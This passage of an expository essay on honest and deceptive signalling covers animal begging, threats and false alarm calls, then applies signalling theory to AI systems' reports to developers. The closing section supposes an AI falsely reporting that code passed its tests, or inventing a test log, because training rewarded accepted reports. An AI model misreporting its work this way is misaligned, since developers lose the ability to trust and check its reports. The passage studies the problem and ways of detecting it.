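so x = 0.275/0.325, or about 85%. This is the threshold rule for false alarms again, with F = 0.275 and D = 0.05. In symbols, x = (d − kb)/(k(a − b)), the formula that Kane and Zollman give.

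Next, let n be the share of healthy chicks that beg. All needy chicks beg, so the true share of begging is

0.2/(0.2 + 0.8n).

The share of begging chicks that are needy is 85% when n, the share of healthy chicks that beg, is about 4.5%. Among 1,000 chicks, 200 beg because they are needy, and about 36 of the 800 healthy chicks also beg.

Let q be the share of begging that parents answer. A healthy chick that begs gains 0.05q on average and loses 0.02, so begging breaks even when q = 0.02/0.05, or 40%. A needy chick gains 0.7 from being fed, so at that rate begging brings it an average of 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.02 = 0.26. Needy chicks therefore always beg, as the calculation assumed.

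A departure by either side sets off a chain of corrections, which the table follows through one cycle.

| Healthy chicks that beg | Begging that parents answer | What selection favours next |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | Parents that feed less, because only 71% of begging is true |
| 10% | 20% | Less false begging, because it gains 0.01 and costs 0.02 |
| 2% | 20% | Parents that feed more, because 93% of begging is true |
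| 2% | 60% | More false begging, because it gains 0.03 and costs 0.02 |

Kane and Zollman compare this to matching pennies, a children's game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Whichever sides the players choose, the loser has a reason to switch.

In the hybrid equilibrium, raising the cost of begging makes parents respond more often but does not make chicks more honest. If the cost rises from 0.02 to 0.04, parents answer 80% of begging instead of 40%, but healthy chicks still beg 4.5% of the time. This is because the cost affects the chick's gains and losses, which determine how often parents respond, while the share of begging that is false depends on the parent's gains and losses. At a cost of 0.05, parents answer all begging and full honesty becomes possible. As the cost approaches zero, parents answer almost none, and the hybrid equilibrium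 merges with the one in which they never feed.

Nearly all of the benefit goes to needy chicks. Healthy chicks do no better than if begging did not exist, because they do equally well whether or not they beg. The parent does slightly worse, by about 0.002, because feeding gains it nothing on average and begging lowers its chicks' fitness. Partial honesty therefore eases Bergstrom and Lachmann's concern that signalling can leave both sides worse off, but the parent still does not benefit.

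Parents also ignore most begging even though most of it is true, so much of the information it carries goes unused. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez measure communication by mutual information, which here is how far the receiver's actions reflect the hidden state. In this example, knowing whether a chick begs removes about 80% of the uncertainty about whether it is needy, but knowing whether its parents feed it removes only about 21%.

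Huttegger and Zollman point out in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory* that a mixed equilibrium can describe either an individual animal that varies its behaviour at random or a population that contains different types. Every healthy chick might beg on 4.5% of occasions, or 4.5% of healthy chicks might beg on every occasion, and parents would face the same odds in both cases.

### Whether evolution gets there

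In that paper, Huttegger and Zollman mainly object that biologists often show that a population would stay at an equilibrium and then assume that evolution would bring it there. To check this assumption, a modeller has to simulate how the population changes. Modellers usually use the replicator dynamics, a set of equations in which each strategy's share grows or shrinks in proportion to how far its fitness is above or below the average.

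Kane and Zollman used these equations in the simulations described earlier, in which costly honest signalling often failed to evolve. They then simulated another 1,000 random games in which the cost of begging was too low for full honesty. Each ran for 50,000 generations instead of 10,000 because change near a hybrid equilibrium is slow. Populations reached the hybrid equilibrium much more often than those in the first set had reached full honesty. It evolved most readily when the cost of begging was low but not extremely low.

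Those two results come from different games, so Kane and Zollman also gave chicks a choice of two signals, one that reduced fitness enough to be fully honest and one that reduced it too little for that. In the vast majority of 1,000 such games, the hybrid equilibrium with the less harmful signal was more likely than full honesty. Full honesty was more likely only when both signals reduced fitness very little.

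The simulations sampled every cost and benefit evenly, but costs and benefits in nature need not be evenly distributed. Many of the simulated costly signals cost far more than honesty required, and full honesty evolves most easily when the cost is near the minimum. Kane and Zollman also left out mutation and chance. Chance could matter because, in the example, no chick at the hybrid equilibrium uses a costly signal, so selection does not act on how parents would respond to one. If parents drifted towards feeding chicks that used it, needy chicks would gain by switching to it whenever it cost less than 0.44, because guaranteed food is worth 0.7 to them and low-cost begging brings only 0.26.

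Without mutation, the hybrid equilibrium is only weakly stable. A population that leaves it circles it indefinitely, neither returning nor drifting further away. *The Robustness of Hybrid Equilibria in Costly Signaling Games* (Huttegger and Zollman, 2016) found that a little mutation makes the population spiral inward and settle close to the predicted mixture. *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria* (Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton, 2024) simulated individual animals instead of smoothly changing proportions, and chance kept the populations from settling. They were drawn to hybrid equilibria but swung around them, often drastically.

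People can reach something similar by learning. In *Communication Without the Cooperative Principle* (2015), Rubin, Bruner and colleagues had volunteers play a signalling game in which the signal cost too little to align the two players' interests. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice's view that speakers and listeners work together to be understood. The players learned to communicate without this cooperation. The published version, *Communication without common interest* (2020), reports that communication was partial, as the theory predicts.

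However, partial communication alone is weak evidence of a hybrid equilibrium. In the Budapest experiment on trade-offs, players also signalled imperfectly when the payoffs favoured complete honesty, apparently because some had not worked out which strategy gave the best payoff. A sharper test is whether changing how much a signal reduces the sender's payoff affects how often receivers believe it but not how often senders lie.

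### Cheats that pay less

The hybrid equilibrium assumes that all healthy chicks are alike. Johnstone and Grafen dropped that assumption in their 1993 paper on dishonesty. Two animals of the same quality may lose different amounts of fitness by giving the same signal, and one that loses unusually little can benefit from exaggerating. Receivers cannot tell it from a better animal, so they respond to the average quality of all animals that give the signal. As long as the exaggerators are few, that average stays high enough to make responding worthwhile.

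For example, suppose that in the begging game, begging costs most chicks 0.1, which is enough to keep healthy ones quiet, but costs a few healthy chicks only 0.02. If this group makes up 3% of healthy chicks and all of them beg, 89% of begging is honest. That is above the parents' threshold of 85%, so parents feed every chick that begs. The cheats gain 0.03 each time they beg, while an ordinary healthy chick would lose 0.05 by copying them. No animal is indifferent between its options, so nothing sets off a cycle.

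This lasts only while something outside the game keeps low-cost cheats below about 4.5% of healthy chicks. If chicks inherited the low cost, selection would make it more common. Above 4.5%, parents would no longer answer every call, and the population would move to a hybrid equilibrium in which low-cost chicks do no better than honest ones. The argument therefore applies best to conditions that selection cannot make more common, such as moulting in mantis shrimps or the approach of death in a courting male.

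How much a signal harms the signaller can also depend on the receiver. Suppose that roaring tires a stag, but that being tired lowers his fitness only if his rival then attacks. *Cost, expenditure and vulnerability* (2017) analyses signals of this kind and finds that they too can be partly informative, where the handicap principle would predict full honesty.

### Several audiences

A fiddler crab waves its claw at both females and rival males. Jonathan Rowell, Stephen Ellner and Kern Reeve (2006) argued in *Why Animals Lie* that a mixed audience like this can allow deception and belief to persist together, because different receivers stand to gain and lose different amounts by believing the same signal.

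Suppose a false display reduces a weak male's fitness by 3 units but adds 2 by deterring rivals and another 4 if females respond. Rivals have a lot to lose from a real fight, so they should keep their distance unless more than 60% of displays are false. Females lose more by choosing a poor mate, so they should stop responding once 30% are false.

When fewer than 30% of displays are false, both rivals and females respond, a bluffer gains 3 on balance, and bluffing spreads. Above 30%, females stop responding, a bluffer loses 1, and bluffing declines. The population therefore settles at 30% false displays, with females responding a quarter of the time, which is the rate at which bluffers break even (2 + 4 × 0.25 = 3). Rivals still give way to every display because their threshold is much higher. A biologist who watched only the males could not explain from their behaviour why bluffing stops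 at 30%.

### Mixed threats

In the earlier example of Enquist's game, where threats are free, the resource was worth 10, a weak animal lost 2 on average in a fight with another weak animal, and it lost 12 when a strong one attacked it. Weak animals did better by lying than by signalling honestly once more than about 63% of animals were weak. In 2000 Számadó showed that liars and honest weak animals can coexist above that threshold, so lying need not take over.

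Let 70% of animals be weak, and let y be the share of weak animals that lie. An honest weak animal gets something only from other honest weak animals, against which it averages 10/2 − 2 = 3. Its expected payoff is

0.7 × 3(1 − y).

A liar takes 10 from each honest weak animal and loses 12 to each strong one. In Számadó's payoffs, two liars that meet average 3 each. A liar can therefore expect

0.7 × [10(1 − y) + 3y] − 0.3 × 12.

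Weak animals do equally well by lying or signalling honestly when y, the share of them that lie, is about 46%. Liars do better than honest weak animals when lying is rarer than this. When it is more common, liars meet too few honest weak animals to make up for the beatings they take. At the balance, just under half of the animals that claim to be strong really are.

Simulations have given conflicting results on whether such mixtures evolve. Számadó, a party to the dispute, recounts it in his 2017 paper. In 2009 he and Szalai had found a wide range of mixtures, including populations in which some animals of each strength were honest and others lied. Hamblin and Hurd then ran simulations that began with random or nearly random strategies, and no signalling evolved, honest or deceptive. In 2013 Helgesen and colleagues objected that Szalai and Számadó had allowed only eight strategies and altered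 some payoffs, and concluded that for mixed threats "there remains no working game theoretical model".

The objection about strategies is partly right. Számadó's liar backs down when its opponent also claims to be strong. A liar that attacked instead would beat every liar that backs down, and it would do no worse against strong rivals, which catch a fleeing liar anyway. A simulation without the attacking liar could therefore make a temporary mixture look like a lasting one. In this example, the mixture lasts even when attacking liars are included. Two of them fight as equals and again average 3, so the share of liars stays at 46%.

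Számadó's 2017 simulations switched the disputed assumptions separately and in combination.

| Assumption | Szalai and Számadó | Helgesen and colleagues | Effect of switching to the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies that can evolve | 8 | 324, of which 36 behave differently | Small |
| Payoff when both animals flee | Reduced by the cost of a fight | Half the resource, with no reduction | Fewer mixtures, but never none |
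| Starting population | The same 8 strategies | Random | Far less signalling, honest or mixed |
| Values of the resource and of fights | About 10,000 combinations | 12 combinations | Almost no mixtures, whatever the other settings |

The earlier condition for honesty explains the last row. If half the animals are weak, lying is disadvantageous only when the harm from a strong rival exceeds V/2 + c. In the main version of Helgesen and colleagues' simulations, the resource was worth 100 and a fight between weak animals did 15 units of harm, so the harm from a strong rival had to exceed about 65. They set it at 50 in some runs, which made honest threats unstable, and at 70 in the rest, which made them barely stable, even before considering mixtures.

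Számadó's choice of payoffs, by contrast, favoured signalling, because he took his 3,000 combinations from six regions where the 2009 simulations had already produced it. His results show that mixtures in those regions persist when more strategies are allowed, but not how common such regions are. He also let the proportion of weak animals evolve, as in 2009, whereas Helgesen and colleagues had held it fixed, and he did not test whether this difference affected the results.

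The starting population is the harder question, because it concerns history. If Számadó is right that threats began as informative movements, these simulations show whether a mixture can grow out of an existing signal, but little about where signals come from. Kane and Zollman also began with random populations and easily got hybrid equilibria, but their chicks and parents had only four strategies each, so a random start already contains many chicks that beg only when needy and many parents that feed only chicks that beg.

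### Recognising a mixture in the field

Biologists have seen parents behave as the hybrid equilibrium predicts, but cannot say whether the equilibrium explains the behaviour. Hugh Drummond, who studies blue-footed boobies, told Quanta Magazine that parents sometimes ignore a chick's intense begging for up to 20 minutes and then suddenly feed it. The parents may be responding only part of the time, or waiting until the food is digested enough to bring up.

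Error is the most obvious rival explanation for a signal that is sometimes false. The biologist R. Haven Wiley, in *Do Mine Ears Deceive Me?*, argues that noise alone can make both honesty and deception stable features of communication. Kane and Zollman accept that a hybrid equilibrium can look like a noisy version of an honest one unless researchers use the right statistics. The most useful difference is that false signals at a hybrid equilibrium are all of one kind. In the begging example, every needy chick begs, 4.5% of healthy chicks also beg, and parents never feed a silent chick. If chicks instead made mistakes 4.5% of the time, about nine of the 200 needy chicks would fail to beg. Real animals also make mistakes, so the test is whether false begging is clearly more common than false silence.

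That test requires a measure of need that does not depend on begging. Hunger also varies continuously, so a chick that a researcher classes as healthy may be hungrier than most, and its begging may be honest. Theorists know little about whether hybrid equilibria exist when need, signals and responses are all continuous. There may also be no deceivers, because the population may be at a partial pooling equilibrium, where every animal in certain neighbouring states sends the same signal. Moderately and very hungry chicks might all beg alike, for example. Chicks in the same state then behave the same way, whereas at a hybrid equilibrium they behave differently.

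Experiments could separate these explanations better than observation. A researcher could play extra begging calls at nests whose chicks have just eaten, so that more of the begging the parents hear is false. If a hybrid equilibrium holds through learning, parents should answer less, healthy chicks should then beg less, and both should recover after the playback ends. Chicks that beg by mistake would have no reason to beg less when parents answer less. If the balance depends on inherited differences, begging would take generations to adjust, so a few weeks of playback would show only whether parents become more sceptical.

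The success of cheats also helps distinguish between these explanations. At a hybrid equilibrium, a healthy chick that begs should do as well as one that keeps quiet. If cheats consistently do better than honest signallers and find the signal easier to produce, Johnstone and Grafen's explanation fits better. If cheats do better and nothing limits their numbers, the signal is probably losing its value.

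A signal in decline is hard to identify from a few seasons of data, because a population cycling around a hybrid equilibrium also has periods when lying rises and trust falls. In a cycle, false signals should become rarer after receivers lose trust, and trust should then return, whereas in a decline trust does not return and eventually even honest animals stop signalling. In the begging example, a needy chick gains 0.7 from food and loses 0.02 by begging, so it should keep begging until parents answer less than about 3% of calls. If parents answer only one call in ten, the signal should be recovering, even though they may seem to have abandoned it, because honest begging is still worthwhile and lying is not. Averages over several cycles are also more useful than any single year, since in the plain replicator model they equal the equilibrium values.

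Song sparrows may offer the best chance to apply these tests. Akçay and colleagues found that individual males differ consistently in how they threaten. Some of the less aggressive males threaten more than their later behaviour justifies, and some aggressive males threaten less. Számadó proposes that these are the weak and strong liars from his simulations, and that frequency dependence maintains them alongside honest males. In the 2017 simulations, though, that combination disappeared under Helgesen and colleagues' payoffs and was replaced by one with a different weak liar. The field studies have not shown that frequency dependence maintains the differences between males. To show this, researchers would have to follow territories over several years and find that males that over-threaten hold them less successfully where many of their neighbours do the same.

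## Why receivers heed alarms that are often false

In the begging example, parents stop answering every call once more than about 15% of begging is false. Alarm calls can be false far more often and still be worth heeding, because a bird that flees from a false alarm loses a few seconds of feeding, while one that ignores a true alarm may be killed by a hawk. By the threshold rule, receivers should tolerate up to D/F false alarms for each true one, where D is the loss from ignoring a true alarm and F is the loss from responding to a false one.

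A rough calculation shows how large D/F can be. Suppose a bird can expect to live another year and feeds for 10 hours a day, which gives it 3,650 more hours of feeding. If ignoring a hawk carries a 2% risk of death, the bird loses 73 hours of feeding on average. A needless flight takes 30 seconds. D/F is then 8,760, so the bird should flee even if only one alarm in several thousand is true. Measuring life in feeding time understates the harm a missed meal does to a starving bird. But even if the ratio were 100 times smaller, fleeing would be worthwhile when just over 1% of alarms were true.

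Deceivers cannot use all of this margin, because honest callers' mistakes take up part of it. Turner, Spike and Magrath (2023), in *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, modelled a species that listens to another species' alarms. A caller that glimpses a distant shape risks either a false alarm or a missed predator. If its threshold for fleeing is 10%, it should call at anything with at least a 10% chance of being a hawk. Most of its alarms may then be false, yet a listener with the same threshold should heed every one. In their model, the most useful alarms came from callers facing similar dangers to the listener, even though these callers made more errors in total. The extra errors were mostly false alarms, which do less harm than missed predators.

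If listeners tolerate nine false alarms for each true one, and honest callers' mistakes already account for four of those, deceivers can add about five more before listeners should stop responding.

Listeners in less danger than the caller should be harder to alarm. Turner and colleagues cite hornbills, which respond to monkeys' alarms for crowned eagles but not to their alarms for leopards, which rarely threaten hornbills. Less obviously, the model also predicts that ignoring some alarms can be better where predators are extremely common, because an animal that fled every time would run out of energy. The threshold rule doesn't account for this because it treats each alarm separately.

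### Drongos that change their call

The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, gets some of its food by giving false alarms. In the Kalahari Desert, drongos follow meerkats and pied babblers (ground-feeding birds) and give true alarms when they see a predator, so the animals they follow can spend less time on watch and more time finding food. But when one of these animals finds something large, the drongo may give a false alarm, wait for the finder to run for cover, and take the food.

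Flower and two colleagues (2014) watched 64 drongos make 688 attempts at theft in about 850 hours. Stolen food made up 23% of the birds' intake by weight, but not all of it came from deception. National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk*, an account of Flower's earlier work, reports that about half of thefts involved a false alarm.

Drongos have an unusually large stock of alarms. Flower's team recorded 51 types of call in drongos' false alarms, including 45 imitations of other species, and individual drongos used between 9 and 32 types. To find out what the imitations add, the researchers gave 20 babblers food and played each one a drongo call that was not an alarm, the drongo's own alarm, and a drongo's imitations of a starling alarm and a babbler alarm. Babblers took longer to resume feeding after either imitation than after the drongo's own alarm. The babbler imitation delayed them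 no longer than the starling imitation.

In a second experiment, 22 babblers heard sets of three alarms, 20 minutes apart. Their responses became shorter when all three alarms were the same, but lasted as long as before when the third was different, whether the change was from the drongo's own alarm to a starling imitation or the reverse.

Wild drongos seem to exploit this. In 151 repeated attempts on the same target, they changed their call 74% of the time. They were more likely to change it after a failure, and more likely to succeed if they did. These last two results were only just statistically significant, and the drongos chose when to switch, so the playback experiment is better evidence that variety works.

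An invented example shows how imitating another species' alarms can keep babblers responding to a drongo's false ones. Suppose babblers should heed a type of alarm if at least 10% of such alarms are true. A drongo gives 2 true alarms and 20 false ones in its own voice. Only 9% are true, so babblers should stop responding. Now suppose the drongo gives half of its false alarms as starling imitations, while real starlings give 5 true alarms. Then 17% of drongo alarms and 33% of starling alarms are true, so babblers should heed both, although the drongo deceives them just as often. The starlings' true alarms keep babblers responding to the imitations, much as coral snakes protect harmless snakes with the same rings.

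Switching calls may not work forever. Flower and colleagues note that babblers could eventually stop responding to any of a drongo's calls, and that a species able to recognise individual drongos could distrust a known thief whatever call it used.

### Monkeys at contested food

Tufted capuchins use false alarms against members of their own group. Wheeler (2009), in *Monkeys crying wolf?*, hung platforms holding banana pieces from trees in Iguazú National Park, Argentina, and observed one group in 321 feeding trials. Capuchins give calls known as hiccups when they meet a wild cat or a snake. Wheeler classed a burst of hiccups as deceptive only if nothing like a predator was visible, the caller did not flee or suddenly scan the ground, no monkey had just attacked it, and no other monkey had called in the previous minute.

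Twenty-five bursts met these conditions, and low-ranking monkeys gave 24 of them. In 20 cases the caller was within two metres of a platform with food, where callers spent only about 43% of their time in those trials. False alarms were also more common when food was on fewer platforms, which dominant monkeys could guard more easily. Wheeler had expected more false alarms when there was less food, but found no significant difference.

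At least one neighbour fled in ten of the 25 cases, and in seven of those the caller probably got more to eat. In the other three, another monkey stayed on the platform.

The observed monkeys gave only four bursts of alarm calls in response to possible predators, so at most 14% of their alarms were true, excluding calls that followed aggression or another alarm. Fleeing was still the better policy if missing a predator would do at least six times as much harm as losing a place at the food.

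Yet capuchins respond less to alarms near food. *Decrease in alarm call response among tufted capuchins in competitive feeding contexts* (Wheeler, 2010) reports how individual monkeys responded to alarms with no visible cause.

| Where the monkey heard the alarm | Alarms | Fled | Only looked around | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from contested food | 44 | 27.3% | 25.0% | 47.7% |
| At the banana trials | 105 | 7.6% | 21.9% | 70.5% |

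Monkeys fled much less often during the trials but looked around almost as often. The threshold rule can explain this if it includes looking around as a third option. Suppose a monkey loses 1 unit by fleeing needlessly and 9 by missing a predator. Suppose also that looking around uses up 0.2 units and prevents two thirds of the harm from a predator. If p is the share of alarms that are true, a monkey expects to lose 1 − p by fleeing, 0.2 + 3p by looking, and 9p by doing neither. It does best to look when p is between about 3% and 20%, and to flee only above that. A monkey that looks around also stays at the food, so a deceptive caller gains nothing.

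A caller can succeed even if each listener usually ignores the call. If six neighbours each independently have a 7.6% chance of fleeing, the chance that at least one flees is 38%. Wheeler's earlier study found a similar rate, ten in 25, though real neighbours probably influence one another.

Monkeys more than two metres from a platform had no food to lose by fleeing, but they fled after only 3.7% of alarms, compared with 23.5% for monkeys just beside a platform. Wheeler suggests that the monkeys away from the platforms may have been farther from the caller, and so from any predator it had seen.

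Capuchins do not seem to recognise false alarms by their sound. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, found at most slight acoustic differences between false alarms and alarms provoked by predators. Away from contested food, capuchins responded equally often to recordings of both. The setting therefore explains their weaker response to alarms near contested food better than the call does. It is less clear whether they distrust alarms there or simply pay less attention to every sound while competing for food.

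The evidence from golden snub-nosed monkeys is weaker, although the sample is much larger. For *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2023) filmed a wild band at a feeding site in China and analysed 7,772 alarms. They classed 3,915 as deceptive and linked only 221 to possible threats. Most of the rest were responses to other alarms. If the classification is right, there were about 18 deceptive alarms for each one linked to a possible threat.

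Deceptive alarms were more common when competition was stronger, for example in winter and bad weather, and females gave more of them than males. The rank of a caller's family unit had no significant effect on how often it gave them, although lower-ranking animals should have more to gain by deceiving. Listeners also responded more often when competition was stronger, the opposite of the capuchins' scepticism. Wang and colleagues filmed a female whose call dispersed other monkeys before she went in to feed, but they do not report how often callers gained food. They also did not play recordings to test whether the monkeys treated these calls as predator alarms.

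### Error, arousal or deception

A false alarm might be an honest mistake, and a researcher on the ground can easily miss what a monkey has seen. Wheeler's conditions exclude many such cases, but the pattern of calling is stronger evidence of deception, because mistakes should not be concentrated among low-ranking monkeys waiting beside food that others control. Wheeler also cites great tits, which gave false alarms when feeding with birds of equal or higher rank but not when they could drive their companions away.

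Arousal is harder to exclude, because competition should make low-ranking animals both more agitated and more likely to benefit from a false alarm. Wheeler, Tiddi and Heistermann (2014) tested the arousal explanation in *Competition-induced stress does not explain deceptive alarm calling in tufted capuchin monkeys* by measuring traces of stress hormones in the monkeys' droppings. Hormone levels were lower in periods with banana platforms than without them, and a monkey's levels were no higher when it had given a false alarm. Wheeler and colleagues think it more likely that monkeys learn to associate calling with getting food.

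Anxiety may still play a part. Moran (2017) summarises later work by Kean and colleagues, in which captive capuchins that gave alarm calls showed more anxiety. Kean and colleagues concluded that a monkey must be anxious to call, but that anxiety alone does not determine whether it calls. This could be consistent with the hormone results, since an animal can behave anxiously without a measurable rise in stress hormones.

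An anxious caller can still deceive in the functional sense, which does not depend on its state of mind. The harder question is whether the call indicates a predator at all. Seyfarth and Cheney (2003), in *Signalers and Receivers in Animal Communication*, describe "alert" calls that meerkats and Diana monkeys give to predators, but also to falling trees and disturbances within the group, so a listener that looks up at such a call during a squabble has not made a mistake.

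This is a serious possibility for snub-nosed monkeys, whose "chuck" call also follows sudden noises and falling objects. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be a general alert or distress call. In that case, more chucks during stronger competition would show only that the monkeys were more agitated. Playing chucks recorded at the feeding site to monkeys away from food, as Wheeler and Hammerschmidt did with hiccups, would help show whether listeners treat them as predator warnings.

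### Discounting by caller

A receiver that knows which callers to distrust can ignore many false alarms without ignoring true ones. In *When ground squirrels cry badger*, Milius describes an experiment by James Hare and Brent Atkins on Richardson's ground squirrels. Hare and Atkins played one squirrel's alarms to a colony while wheeling a stuffed badger towards it, and played another squirrel's alarms with no badger. By the tenth false alarm, listeners no longer became vigilant when they heard the second caller. They still responded strongly to the first, even when the badger no longer appeared.

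Ten false alarms is not many if a mistake could be fatal. Suppose a squirrel treats each new caller as if that caller had already given one true alarm and one false one. After n false alarms in a row, it estimates that 1/(n + 2) of the caller's alarms are true. This estimate falls to 10% after 8 false alarms and to 1% after 98. Squirrels may stop heeding a caller early because ignoring a single caller carries little risk. If a badger does come, others will probably call too.

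In *The More the Scarier*, Sloan and Hare (2008) found that adult ground squirrels spent more of their time vigilant after hearing two callers than after hearing one, though juveniles did not. A second caller can add a lot of information. If 10% of single alarms are true, and a second squirrel is eight times as likely to call when there is a predator as when there is not, its call raises the chance of a predator to 47%. The call adds much less information if the second caller is only reacting to the first, as snub-nosed monkeys often seem to do.

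Richardson's ground squirrels do not appear to discount young callers as a group. Swan and Hare (2008), in *Signaler and Receiver Ages do not Affect Responses to Richardson's Ground Squirrel*, found no difference in vigilance after juvenile and adult calls, and detected no acoustic difference between the calls.

Vervet monkeys discount callers more selectively. *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates* (Cheney and Seyfarth, 1996) describes playback experiments in which a vervet repeatedly heard one monkey's leopard alarm when there was no leopard, and soon stopped responding. It still responded strongly to the same monkey's eagle alarm. But vervets that had stopped responding to a monkey's "wrr", a call about a neighbouring group, also responded weakly to the same monkey's "chutter", a different-sounding call about the same thing. Vervets seem to judge a caller's reliability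 separately for each subject. Switching to another predator alarm, as drongos do, should therefore work less well on vervets than on babblers, unless the new call also seems to come from a different animal.

Siberian jays respond to an alarm according to their social relationship with the caller. They live in small groups that defend a territory and the food stored there. To get at food, neighbours sometimes intrude and give the call for a perched hawk when there is none. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, played hawk calls to breeding jays in northern Sweden while each fed alone. On average, breeders left the food 0.3 seconds after the call of a former group member and 9.2 seconds after a stranger's. They also stayed away longer after a former group member's call, for 437 seconds compared with 184.

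Only 12 birds took part in that comparison, but the difference was large. The birds had last lived with the former group member two to five years earlier, and neither kinship nor the length of time they had lived together significantly affected their response. In a second experiment, with 28 pairs of neighbours, breeders responded to neighbours much as they did to strangers, so familiarity alone was not enough for trust. The jays also did not trust strangers more than neighbours, as they should have if they distrusted only birds that had already deceived them.

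The researchers observed false hawk calls about every fifth day and perched hawks about every 8.5 months, or 259 days. That is about 52 false calls for each hawk. If each hawk prompts one true call, about 2% of hawk calls are true. Ignoring every call would then be better than always fleeing only if missing a hawk did less than about 52 times as much harm as a needless flight.

A ratio of 52 is low when the bird's life may be at risk. Jays stayed away about six minutes longer after a former group member's call than they did with no call, so 52 such absences add up to a little over five hours. For a bird with 3,650 hours of feeding ahead of it, ignoring the calls would be better only if missing a hawk raised its risk of death by less than about 0.15 percentage points. The added risk may be that small for a perched hawk, which jays often approach and mob, but hawks are the main cause of death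 in this population.

This calculation leaves out several factors. Observers may have missed hawks, false calls or both. A jay's own group probably gives many of the true calls, so intruders' calls may be true even less than 2% of the time. A jay that flees from an intruder's call also risks losing its stored food as well as its time, so a needless flight is more harmful.

Calls from outsiders also had some effect on the jays. The birds stayed at the food for 45 seconds on average when they heard no call, but left within about 9 to 20 seconds of a call from a stranger or neighbour. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers recorded the birds' undisturbed behaviour in a different year. The delay before leaving may have given the jays time to look for a hawk themselves.

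It is unclear how jays identify trustworthy callers. They may remember individual voices, or they may trust calls that resemble their own, since former group members sounded more alike than neighbours or strangers did. If they rely on resemblance, they might believe an intruder that could imitate the local call.

Breeders with young may already be an easier target for intruders. In an earlier experiment, breeders feeding with juveniles all left immediately when they heard a stranger's hawk call. Cunha and Griesser suggest that young jays learn what the call means by watching experienced birds respond, so adults with young heed every caller. A neighbour that gives a false alarm near such a family can then get at its food.

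## Which sources of honesty are present in AI reports to humans

Suppose a developer asks an AI system to write a program, and the system reports that the program is finished and has passed its tests. The system is the signaller, the developer is the receiver, and the hidden state is whether the program works. Like a jay that hears a hawk call, the developer can act on the report or look more closely first.

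Suppose a developer can check an AI's report in one hour, the check always reveals any fault, and an undetected fault wastes ten hours later. If a share f of reports is false, accepting them all wastes an average of 10f hours per report, while checking them all takes one hour each. Accepting reports unchecked therefore saves time only if fewer than 10% are false. A bird can benefit from heeding alarms that are 90% false because a needless flight does little harm. Believing a false report that all is well does more harm, so such reports have to be true far more often.

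An AI system can benefit from a false report if its training favoured reports that people accept. During training, a person or a program scores the system's outputs, and training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This score, called reward, corresponds to fitness in the comparison with animals.

### Words that take no effort

An AI system needs about as much computation to write a false sentence as a true one, as Lachmann and colleagues observed of human speech. But honesty takes more work when the task itself is included. To report truthfully that a program has passed its tests, the system must write a working program and run the tests, whereas to report it falsely, the system only has to write the sentence. In Grafen's model, a better male loses proportionally less by signalling than a worse one, but here the dishonest system has the advantage. Asking for longer reports would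 not change this, because the system can invent a detailed test log almost as easily as a short one.

Careful writing was once some evidence of effort, and AI tools have weakened that link in messages between humans too. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested whether readers have adjusted by asking 647 people in the United States to imagine receiving an email and rate its sender. One group learned that the sender had written the email, a second that AI had generated it, and a third only that AI might have been involved. A fourth group got no information about its origin.

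Readers who knew that AI had generated the email formed a much worse impression of the sender. Those who got no information rated the sender almost exactly as if a human had written the whole email. Even readers who knew that AI might be involved were too generous by Zhu and Molnar's standard, which averages the ratings for human-written and AI-generated emails, weighted by the probability of each. For example, if a reader would rate the sender of a human-written email 80 and the sender of an AI-generated one 40, and a quarter of such emails come from AI, the reader should rate the sender of an email of unknown origin 70. In the previous two weeks, 46% of the participants had used AI tools to write messages, so inexperience with the tools does not explain the lack of suspicion.

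*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) examined what readers infer from a message when they know that AI helped write it. In two studies with 399 participants, some messages carried a label saying that AI had helped write parts of them. In the first study, participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to send the message. The first rating divided by the sum of the two measures how strongly the message indicates warmth. Ratings of 8 and 2 give 0.8, while ratings of 7 and 5 give 0.58, close to the 0.5 of a message that reveals nothing about warmth.

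When a message was labelled as AI-assisted, readers took an apology as weaker evidence of warmth and an accusation as weaker evidence of coldness. In the second study, the label lowered ratings of the sender's warmth after thanks and apologies but not after boasts and accusations. Readers therefore seem to infer less from a message written with AI assistance, rather than take the assistance as a sign of bad character. Receivers should likewise infer less from any signal that has become easier to produce.

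Both studies used imaginary scenarios and asked about the character of a human sender. A developer who reads an AI system's own report already knows where it came from, so Zhu and Molnar's unsuspecting readers are a poor comparison. The developer may also find the system cold and still believe that the tests passed. The results do suggest that a reader can know in general that polished writing now takes little effort and still fail to apply this to a particular message.

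### Sentences that resemble honest reports

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober apply the idea of biological mimicry to machine consciousness. In humans, certain behaviour, such as talking about one's feelings, reliably accompanies consciousness. If a machine behaves similarly because its makers designed it to resemble humans in this respect, that design explains the behaviour whether or not the machine is conscious, so an observer can't infer consciousness from the behaviour alone. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of human text, fit this description when they write about feelings.

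The argument removes one reason to believe that a machine is conscious, but it does not show that the machine is not conscious. Similarly, the viceroy butterfly's resemblance to the monarch did not prove that it was toxic, but it turned out to have toxins of its own.

When human programmers write that they ran the tests and everything passed, they have usually run them. A language model may write the same sentence because such sentences tend to appear at the end of a programming task, so its confident, professional wording is weak evidence that it ran any tests.

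However, a developer can check whether the tests ran, whereas there is no agreed way to check whether a machine is conscious. If the developer checks 100 of the system's reports and finds 97 true, that record is evidence about similar future reports, even if the system learned the wording by imitation. The mimicry argument is therefore much weaker for claims that people can compare with the facts than for claims about the system's inner states, such as "I was careful" or "I am confident", where a record is harder to build.

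### Readings of internal activity

The words of a report are not an index signal, since the system can write "all tests passed" whatever its internal state. A better candidate is the system's activations, the numbers a language model computes as it writes. Its words depend on these numbers. If the activations encode that the system skipped the tests, a tool that reads them might reveal the false report.

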